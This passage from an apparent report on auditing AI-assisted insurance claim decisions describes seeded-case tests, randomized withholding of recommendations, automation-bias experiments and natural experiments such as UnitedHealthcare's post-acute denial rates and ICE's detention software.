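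| Record | What to expect if Cigna is right | What to expect if the plaintiffs are right |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shown before sign-off | The codes and policy for each claim | A list of claims, or only a count |
| Time to sign a batch | Longer for larger batches | A few seconds, whatever the size |
| Unusual claims | They take longer | They take no longer |
| Claims removed from a batch | Some, which the director then pays or investigates | Almost none |

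The auditor could also time physicians who know the policies as they compare the codes on a sample of mismatched claims. If the fastest sound comparison takes five seconds, 300,000 claims would take about 417 hours, more than four times the reported total. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims would have needed 168 hours, about half of a full-time schedule over those two months. That is possible, so the scorecard counts alone don't refute Cigna's account. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim would nearly refute it, so the auditor needs the original time stamps to check how that time was measured. For example, the clock may have started only when a doctor clicked to sign, after looking through the batch.

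Even if the records supported Cigna, they would show only that its directors checked whether the codes matched. The software's output would still have decided the claim for a patient like van Terheyden, whose reason for needing the test was not in the codes.

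## Controlled tests of reviewers

The most direct way to test whether an AI advises or decides is to run an experiment. In the earlier notation, the auditor keeps the facts of a case, x, the same, changes the recommendation, a, and checks whether the decision D(x,a) changes. An experiment is necessary because time stamps can show that a medical director never opened a patient's records, but they can't show what the director would have decided if the software had recommended something else.

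### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. To make one, the auditor takes a closed claim on which several experts agreed without seeing any AI output, and changes only the recommendation. For a claim like the kitchen one, the auditor could pick a file in which the plumber's report clearly describes a burst pipe and set the recommendation to "deny, old staining". Hale, who reads every file, would pay the claim, while Brandt, who follows the software, would deny it.

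The case then goes through the normal queue, with the usual screens and time targets. The system blocks the decision before any letter or payment goes out.

If reviewers correct 45 of 60 wrong recommendations, their catch rate is 75%. A sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty, which the auditor can express with the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take almost 300 seeded cases.

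The formula is valid only if the 60 results are independent, which they aren't if a few reviewers handled them all. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If six reviewers each handled ten cases and ρ is 0.2, the 60 cases carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 54% to 89%. Testing many reviewers on a few cases each is therefore better.

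A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate, so the test also needs closed claims with correct recommendations. It needs a comparison group too, because reviewers might have made the same mistakes without the AI. The auditor can give the same 60 files to similar reviewers with no recommendation attached. If they decide 57 correctly, the wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If they also get only 45 right, the files were hard and the AI did no measurable harm. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on predicting incomes and reoffending, used a similar baseline. It counted how often people working alone gave the same answer as wrong AI recommendations they never saw.

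The catch rate also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Reviewers may notice at once that the software has denied a claim by treating an active policy as expired, yet miss an error that is only apparent from page 9 of a medical record. The best errors to plant are ones the software has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.

Seeded cases sometimes look artificial, and insurers may object to the test for that reason. An old date or a claim number out of sequence can reveal that a case was planted. After the test, the auditor can ask reviewers which cases they thought were planted and check whether they did better than chance. Reviewers may also notice the test if it includes too many seeded cases. If the software is normally wrong 2% of the time, adding 60 wrong recommendations to 600 ordinary cases raises the error rate to about 11%, and reviewers may start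 to distrust it. Adding the same 60 to 6,000 ordinary cases raises the rate only to about 3%.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

An auditor can also measure the AI's influence without showing anyone a false recommendation. The software processes every case as usual and stores its output, but a random draw determines whether the reviewer sees it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe the tool as "silently deployed" on cases where the output is hidden. The auditor can use the stored output to identify which of those cases the AI recommended denying.

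Suppose there are 1,000 such cases. Reviewers deny 450 of the 500 in which they see the recommendation (90%) and 300 of the 500 in which they don't (60%). The effect of showing it is 30 percentage points, and the 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 √(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500),

or roughly 25 to 35 points.

The random draw matters because reviewers differ so much. When researchers gave identical cases to staff at an insurance company, underwriters' prices differed by a median of 55% and claims adjusters' payouts by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. An auditor who compared one team using the AI with another team without it might only measure the difference between the teams.

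The 30-point gap is a net effect, because a few reviewers may react against the software and pay claims they would otherwise have denied. Let u be the share of claims that reviewers deny only when they see the recommendation, and v the share they deny only when they don't. The gap, u − v, is 30%, while the share of decisions that the recommendation changes is u + v. Reviewers who saw the recommendation paid only 10% of claims, so v can't exceed 10%. The AI therefore changed between 30% and 50% of the decisions, before allowing for sampling error. If a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended action, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume, v is zero and the share is 30%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the same point about studies of time saved with AI, where randomizing reveals the average effect but only sets limits on the share of tasks in which the AI helped.

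To learn whether the changed decisions were better or worse, the auditor needs experts to judge all 1,000 files without knowing which group each came from. The table gives one possible result.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the insurer should deny | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, claims wrongly paid | 10 | 110 |
| Claims the insurer should pay | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, claims wrongly denied | 60 | 10 |
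| All denials | 450 | 300 |
| All errors | 70 | 120 |

Here, errors fell from 120 to 70 when reviewers saw the AI's recommendations, but wrongful denials rose from 10 to 60. If the AI wrongly recommended denying a claim, the claimant had a 10% chance of denial when the reviewer didn't see the recommendation and a 60% chance when the reviewer did. The insurer could truthfully say that the AI made its reviewers more accurate, and an audit that reported only overall accuracy would miss the increase in wrongful denials.

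The system has to hide all of the AI's output, including its summary, any preselected answer and any sign of which queue it chose. If reviewers know a claim came from the queue for doubtful claims, they can guess the recommendation, and the test will understate the AI's influence.

A harder problem is that reviewers learn from the cases in which they see the output. An adjuster may notice that the software tends to recommend denying claims that involve old stains, and start denying them even when the recommendation is hidden. The gap between the two groups would then shrink because the AI had become more influential. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over time. They propose randomizing people instead of cases, so that some reviewers always see the output, some never do, and others start or stop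 seeing it on staggered dates.

With that design, the auditor can separate the effect of first using the AI from the effect of getting used to it. If showing the recommendation raises denials by 10 points among newcomers and by 30 points among people who have used it for six months, habit accounts for 20 of the 30 points. But the estimates become less precise, and a small insurer may not have enough reviewers to fill all the groups.

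*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a trial on real court cases that randomized whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. It found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

### A Chilean insurer's experiment

One insurer has randomly assigned an alert to some of the people who decide its claims. The Asociación Chilena de Seguridad (ACHS), a nonprofit, insures about 2.6 million Chilean workers against accidents at work. Physicians in its clinics decide whether an injury is work-related, which determines whether ACHS covers it. This is a coverage decision rather than a medical one, and many of the physicians are new to making it.

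In November 2019, ACHS introduced a pop-up message in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. The message appeared when a physician entered a diagnosis that ACHS had rarely covered, and warned that the diagnosis had a high probability of being ineligible. A machine-learning model had calculated that probability from earlier decisions. ACHS extended the message to all its clinics in February 2020.

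*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) compared the two groups of clinics before and during the pilot. The alert reduced coverage for the affected diagnoses by 3.9 percentage points, or 11%. Physicians approved many claims despite the warning, so the alert influenced their decisions but did not determine them. The effect came mainly from diagnoses that ACHS had covered at intermediate rates, for which physicians would have been least certain.

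The alert also seems to have made decisions more accurate by ACHS's own standard. A committee in each clinic reviews physicians' decisions and can reverse them. The committees did not know which cases had triggered an alert, and they reversed 63% fewer decisions for those diagnoses, a drop of 2 percentage points. But each committee consisted of the clinic's head physician, its administrative manager and an assistant, so fewer reversals mean closer agreement with the insurer. If ACHS had been refusing some diagnoses too often, a model trained on its past decisions could have spread that mistake while reducing reversals. An auditor who repeated this test would need independent experts instead of the committee.

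### Recording the reviewer's judgment first

A judgment-first test shows how far a reviewer moves on a particular case. The reviewer reads the file and records a view. The system then shows the AI's output, and the reviewer records a final decision. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say a physician expects a patient to need 20 days in a nursing home. The software predicts 14 days, and the physician settles on 16. The weight of advice is (16 − 20)/(14 − 20), or 0.67, so the physician moved two-thirds of the way towards the software. A value of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it completely.

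The measure is undefined when the reviewer's first answer equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. If the physician starts at 15 days, sees a prediction of 14 and ends at 13, the weight is 2, although the answer changed by only two days. Studies often cut off values below 0 or above 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can mask the true effect. They add a regression that estimates how much the first answer and the advice each contribute to the final answer.

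When reviewers choose between paying and denying a claim, the auditor can count how often they change their minds after disagreeing with the AI. Researchers in the Netherlands did this kind of count with 29 insurance physicians, who assess claims for disability benefits. Each physician read six case descriptions and predicted whether the claimant's ability to work would improve, worsen or stay the same, then saw a statistical model's prediction. The physicians disagreed with the model in 92 of 174 judgments and changed their minds in 20 of those, or 22%. In 15 of the 20, they became more pessimistic. They never changed their minds when the model agreed with them. The model was advisory for these physicians, at least on written cases, but nobody had established which predictions were right.

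A reviewer may have good reason to switch to the AI's answer, and should do so if the software flags a policy clause that the reviewer overlooked. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, but people on average move only about 30% of the way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information, instead of counting how often they accept the AI's advice. An insurance auditor can apply the same idea by counting switches to right answers separately from switches to wrong ones, and should expect a careful reviewer to make many of the first kind and few of the second.

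Since the extra step can make reviewers more careful than usual, this test also needs a comparison group. The auditor could randomly assign some cases to the judgment-first process and leave the rest in the ordinary workflow. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong recommendations in the first group and 40% in the second, the difference shows how many more the insurer could catch by adopting the process.

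### Experiments on automation bias

The case against relying on human reviewers owes much to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research suggested people could not reliably do what any of these policies asked of them, and that the policies gave a false sense of security.

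Some of Green's examples show people trusting algorithms too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Other examples show people overruling algorithms for the worse. US judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. But staff who screened reports of child neglect in one Pennsylvania county overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green proposed making agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Insurance regulators could ask for the same evidence, and a controlled test would be a good way to provide it.

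Later experiments with professionals have given mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues ran a judgment-first test with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an AI's answers with their sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

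The average does not show that physicians resisted wrong answers much less often when they thought a source supported them. In 48 instances, a physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 instances where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The experiment did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognize. Still, an auditor who tested reviewers only with wrong recommendations that had no apparent support could measure a catch rate above 90%, even if the same reviewers would miss most errors that seemed well supported.

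Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. Estimates generally improved with the AI. But in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was right changed it to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

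The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong predictions alone would be higher. But some experts may have changed their answers by chance, since people often give different estimates when they see the same image twice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

Professionals can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

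Studies of automation bias may differ largely because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When experts did show the bias in their own kind of work, it was much weaker.

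Insurers can fairly cite this against anyone who assumes that their medical directors behave like online volunteers. But expertise doesn't help much without time to use it, and physicians in experiments usually don't have 60 other requests waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. Insurers and their critics therefore can't assume that an insurer's reviewers would catch errors at the same rate as reviewers in a hospital study.

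### Explanations, training and deciding first

Trials give little reason to expect that explanations from the software will be enough to prevent automation bias, though insurers often respond to worries about it by adding them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

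*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "staining pattern consistent with long-term seepage" gives an adjuster nothing to check. One that cites the policy clause and links to the plumber's report lets the adjuster find out in a minute that the pipe burst. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could read the AI's sources, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to have support. An auditor should therefore plant some errors that come with plausible citations.

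There is less evidence on training. The *International AI Safety Report* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system only as a potential remedy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* reanalyzed an experiment in which telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting the parts of the input it used, probably because the accuracy figure helped them tell when the AI's judgment was better than their own. This suggests telling reviewers the software's error rate for each type of claim, rather than giving them a general warning to stay alert.

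The error rate that reviewers are given also has to be accurate. Lijo tested an AI model that checked another model's drafts against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and missed an error in 22.5% of the drafts, having previously missed none. People may react less sharply, but a sales brochure that overstates a claims tool's accuracy could also lead them to check less and miss errors.

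Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation can still over-rely on it, although deciding first reduced over-reliance in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues mentioned earlier. The physicians who abandoned right answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had all recorded their own answer first. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

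Making corrections easier may be the least expensive remedy. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and that those with favorable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. An adjuster does a similar check when software fills in the cause and date of a loss.

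### Missing tests of adjusters and underwriters

No published experiment seems to have measured how often claims adjusters or underwriters follow wrong AI recommendations. The closest evidence comes from the Chilean and Dutch physicians. In health insurance, the Becker's Payer Issues article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* quotes the researchers as saying that no studies have compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI.

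Other research on insurance answers different questions. Liu's *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (2024) analyzes a large experiment in which a leading Chinese insurance agency gave some of its agents AI estimates of how much customers wanted insurance. The experiment concerned sales, but it shows that an insurance business can withhold AI output from some of its staff. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) tests an underwriting system on 500 selected cases. It names over-reliance by underwriters as a risk but measures only the AI's performance. TechSpot reports that adjusters have posted critical reviews of AI on the jobs site Glassdoor, but someone who dislikes a tool may still follow it.

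This gap has little to do with technical difficulty. An insurer already has the closed files, the reviewers and the software, and at 14 minutes per case, a seeded test of 60 cases would take reviewers about 14 hours. Insurers may have run such tests privately, in which case a regulator could ask for the results.

### Running a test without harming anyone

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care, so researchers sometimes disguise what they are studying. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on biased hiring software in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified and belonged to the two racial groups being compared. The fifth was unqualified and of another race, and was included to obscure the study's purpose.

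An insurer testing its own employees should be open with them about the tests. It can announce that test cases may appear at any time during the year, without saying when or which ones. The auditor can then compare review times and override rates on ordinary claims before and during the test. If overrides on ordinary claims double during the test weeks, the measured catch rate overstates the rate in normal work.

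Reviewers who take extra care during a test usually catch more wrong recommendations, so a low catch rate is more convincing than a high one. Reviewers who miss most of the wrong recommendations when they know they are being tested are unlikely to catch more during routine work.

No claimant should lose money or treatment because of a test. Testing on closed files is safest, provided the system keeps test decisions out of other records. Otherwise, a planted fraud flag, for example, could raise the customer's next premium. If the auditor withholds the AI's recommendations on live claims, then before the insurer sends a denial notice, a second qualified reviewer should decide each proposed denial without seeing the AI's output. The test would still measure the first reviewer's decision. Urgent treatment requests should stay out of the test because a second review takes time.

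The test may also reveal past harm. If reviewers miss 15 of 60 planted errors, and those errors copy mistakes the software has made, some past claimants probably received the same wrong denials. The insurer should search its closed claims for these denials and reopen the cases.

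## Comparisons within live claims data

An auditor can't always run an experiment. The insurer may refuse, and a court examining denials from three years ago can't go back and hide the software's recommendations from half the reviewers. But ordinary events sometimes change what reviewers see for reasons unrelated to the claims. An insurer switches on a new tool, a server fails, or a cutoff of 70 separates a claim that scores 70 from a nearly identical one that scores 69. Economists call these natural experiments, and an auditor can use them to compare decisions on similar claims that came with different recommendations.

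Without a random draw, though, the auditor has to assume that the claims being compared are alike, and look for signs that they aren't.

| Comparison | Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tool arrives | Without the tool, decisions would have stayed the same or moved in step with a comparison group's | Decisions were already changing beforehand |
| Just above and just below a score threshold | The claims are alike, and only the recommendation changes at the threshold | Claims pile up on one side |
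| During an outage or a known model error | The fault struck cases regardless of their merits | Staff set difficult cases aside until the repair |
| Before and after a new model version | Nothing else changed at the same time | Decisions also shift on claims where both versions agree |
| Between reviewers who get cases by chance | The queue ignores what is in the file | Some reviewers get longer or costlier files |

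### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

The best-known before-and-after figures come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. But post-acute care is a small part of all requests, so the company's overall denial rate only rose from 7.3% to 7.6%, and a regulator watching that rate would have seen little change. The subcommittee's staff urged CMS to collect the figures by type of service and to audit insurers whose denials jump.

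The rise coincided with new technology. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare was testing a model that approved some requests automatically. According to an internal agenda from that March, the insurer's Medicare Advantage division would move post-acute care to naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. The first full year under naviHealth was 2022.

A shift towards the kinds of facility that insurers refuse most often does not explain the rise, so the technology remains a possible cause. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare denied 43.6% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 53.7% of those for long-term acute care hospitals. If it had applied its 2019 rates for each kind of facility to the requests it received in 2022, it would have denied about 8.7% of them, the same as in 2019. The patients seeking each kind of care might still have changed, although the Senate staff found no sign that Medicare Advantage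 members needed less post-acute care than before.

Comparing the insurer with others provides a further check, because they all faced the same Medicare rules and pandemic. The table gives denial rates for skilled nursing facilities.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

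From 2020 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's rate rose by 8.5 percentage points and CVS's by 0.7. The difference gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 7.8 points, or 6.7 if Humana is the comparison. That would be the effect of whatever UnitedHealthcare did differently if the insurers' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But their trends already differed before 2021, as UnitedHealthcare's rate nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020 while Humana's fell. A model still in testing in early 2021 is unlikely to have caused that increase.

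Humana is also an imperfect comparison because it had been a naviHealth client since 2017. Its low and fairly steady denial rate suggests that an insurer can hire naviHealth without a surge in denials, though the two insurers may have used it differently.

UnitedHealthcare rejected the staff's account. A spokesperson quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* said the account ignored Medicare criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care. Those criteria might explain why insurers deny more post-acute care than other care, but not why denials surged at one insurer. All three insurers had to follow the criteria, which had barely changed since 2019 apart from temporary relaxations during the pandemic.

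Denial rates can surge for reasons other than software. The staff found that Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after the training sessions described earlier, and had no evidence that software was responsible. UnitedHealthcare's figures fit the explanation that its new tools led reviewers to deny more care, but a new vendor with stricter reviewers and no software could have produced the same figures.

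Annual rates are too coarse, but an auditor inside the company could use daily data and the exact activation date to compare requests that arrived just before the tool was turned on with those that arrived just after. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked into jail just before and just after a risk score came into use, and found that courts detained fewer people before trial after the change. A staggered launch is even more useful. naviHealth started a home health program for UnitedHealthcare members in Georgia and planned to extend it to other markets during 2022, so an auditor could compare Georgia with the markets still waiting.

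The auditor should also keep the list of services constant. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health requests in 2022 as in 2021, and told the staff it had begun requiring authorization for some services that hadn't needed it before. If reviewers approve most of the new requests, the overall denial rate falls even though nobody has become more lenient.

### The auto authorization model

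Minutes from a UnitedHealthcare committee come closer to showing a tool's effect. In March 2021 the committee saw a presentation on the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", named after the company's Healthcare Economics department. The model either approved requests automatically or "force pended" them, setting them aside for a review team. It weighed the service's current denial rate, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money saved by not using a human reviewer.

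According to the April minutes, initial testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". In May the committee tentatively approved the model. Members worried about the cost of rising manual review rates in the Medicare Advantage division, and agreed to reconsider whether some requests should go to people instead of being decided automatically.

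The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes in a footnote that the April minutes indicate that clinicians using the technology denied requests more often, not that the model took over denials from them. This is evidence that the technology influenced clinicians' decisions, but its role could still have been advisory.

UnitedHealthcare's explanation may be right. If software finds a test result that a physician overlooked, and the physician denies the request because of it, the physician has made a better decision. To check, the auditor would have independent physicians decide the test cases whose outcome changed, without knowing which review produced which answer. The auditor should also check how often the testing turned up missed evidence in the patient's favor, because a tool that only searches for reasons to deny will raise the denial rate even if every reason it finds is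 true.

Routing could also have raised denials. If the model sent reviewers 25% of requests instead of the 20% in the earlier routing example, and they still denied 30% of what they saw, the overall denial rate would rise from 6% to 7.5% without any reviewer becoming stricter. This is worth checking because of the committee's concern about manual review rates.

The Senate staff reported no figure for the increase seen in testing, and they connected the model to the surge in post-acute denials mainly by timing. The minutes give an auditor reason to request the test data, which would resolve most of these questions.

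### Comparing claims on either side of a threshold

Score thresholds can provide stronger evidence than dates. A hypothetical car insurer's software scores each claim from 0 to 100 for suspected fraud. If a claim scores 70 or more, the adjuster's screen recommends referring it to an investigator. Below 70, the screen shows no recommendation, and adjusters never see the score. A driver whose claim scores 69 is probably much like one whose claim scores 70, but the adjuster sees a recommendation only for the second.

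| Score | Claims | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 65–69 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 70–74 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 75–79 | 1,000 | 48% |

Claims with higher scores look more suspicious anyway, so subtracting 14% from 46% would overstate the effect of the recommendation. On each side of the threshold, the referral rate rises by two percentage points per band. Extending both trends to the threshold, half a band away, gives 15% just below it and 45% just above. The estimated effect from this method, called regression discontinuity, is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 36.

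If the recommendation never discourages a referral, then out of 100 claims near the threshold, adjusters would refer 15 anyway, refer 30 only because the software recommended it, and leave 55 alone either way. The auditor can also find out what the extra referrals achieved. Suppose investigators find fraud in six of every 100 claims just below the threshold and nine of every 100 just above it. The 30 extra investigations then caught three more frauds and delayed payment to the other 27 drivers.

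This estimate applies only near the threshold. Adjusters might follow almost every recommendation on claims that score 95. The estimate fails if adjusters edit a claim's details to get it under 70, which would leave an unusual number of claims at 68 and 69. A second rule at the same score, such as one that sends every claim from 70 upwards to a senior adjuster, could also distort it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, faced that last problem in Kentucky's courts. The state scored defendants from 0 to 24 but told judges only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, those who scored 13 or less. Afterwards, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the cutoff than just above it. But defendants who scored 14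 were also labeled "high" and more often had a felony record. Albright therefore subtracted the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%. Some judges may have begun consulting the risk levels only when the law required it, and allowing for this puts the increase at 30–40%.

Most judges already had the prediction before the law, so the recommendation told them little new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges would take less of the blame for a mistake, because they could now share it with whoever wrote the recommendation. A medical director might feel the same about a screen that recommends denial. If so, a label such as "deny" would influence reviewers more than the underlying score. That would support the NAIC's distinction between systems that suggest an answer and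 those that only provide information.

An auditor shouldn't rely on averages, because they can hide a tool's effect on individual decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a risk score used in Virginia's courts to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk, nonviolent offenders. Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But introducing the score had no net effect on incarceration, because judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers. Similarly, a health insurer's denial rate could stay at 8% after it adopts a tool, even if the tool changes which patients are denied.

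A result from one threshold may not hold after the insurer changes the threshold. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges and found that the measured effect of recommendations changed with the threshold at which the algorithm made them. If the car insurer lowers its threshold to 60, adjusters will see many more recommendations and may respond to each one differently, so the auditor should measure the effect again.

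### Model errors and outages

An insurer's incident log may list errors that nobody would have been allowed to introduce deliberately. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had such an error in software it introduced in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The software scored each report's risk from 1 to 20, but a fault fed it wrong inputs, often zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the staff had seen.

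The tool did influence decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports before and after the tool arrived, probably because it investigated as many as its staff could handle. But among reports that the correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff didn't always follow the scores, though. They investigated only 66% of the reports labeled "mandatory", even though they needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

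The comparison shows that staff drew on information besides the score, but not that they caught 43% of the mistaken labels. A wrong score doesn't prove that a family needed no investigation, and nobody knows what staff would have done with the same reports and no label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Staff could still see the records behind the score, including the history the software had misread, and they had learned to screen reports before the software existed. New adjusters who are given only an AI summary have neither the records nor that experience. The study couldn't test these explanations, but an auditor could compare adjusters hired before and after the tool was introduced.

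People don't always catch the same kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenses and to discount those that were mistakenly high. An auditor can't infer from either study which errors a claims team will miss.

During an outage, adjusters see no recommendations. Once the system is working again, the auditor can run the affected claims through it to see what it would have recommended. Suppose it would have recommended denying 200 of them, and adjusters denied 120 of those, or 60%. If adjusters deny 90% of the claims it recommends denying on ordinary days, the gap is 30 percentage points, as in the earlier randomized example. But adjusters may have postponed difficult claims during the outage, and the loss of automatic approvals may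 have lengthened their queue. The auditor should check that they decided a normal number and mix of claims that day.

### Changes of model version

A new version of the insurer's AI changes the recommendation on some claims but not others. The auditor can identify which by running both versions on stored claims from before and after the switch. Suppose that, among claims the old version recommends paying and the new version recommends denying, adjusters denied 20% before the switch and 65% after it. On claims where the versions agree, denials rose from 10% to 12%. Subtracting this 2-point rise from the 45-point increase leaves about 43 points attributable to the new recommendation.

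In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made an unusually blunt change of this kind by removing its software's option to recommend releasing an immigrant. The software could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the software's recommendation.

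ICE made the same defense as many insurers. Its spokesperson said that officers always make the final custody decisions, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Even if that was true of every case in Hausman's data, a change in the software halved the number of people released. Immigration enforcement was also tightening in 2017 for other reasons, so the estimate of the software's effect depends on how suddenly releases fell. Albright adds that the software's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, but this matters less to an auditor because the software produces both.

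Frequent updates give an auditor more chances to make the comparison. *The Human Factor* draws on 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 successive versions of its algorithm. An insurer that updates its claims model every quarter would have a similar series if it kept the old versions.

### Reviewers who receive cases by chance

Many claims systems assign each new file to the next available adjuster. If the assignment doesn't depend on what is in the file, every adjuster gets a similar mix over a year, and large differences in their decisions come from the adjusters.

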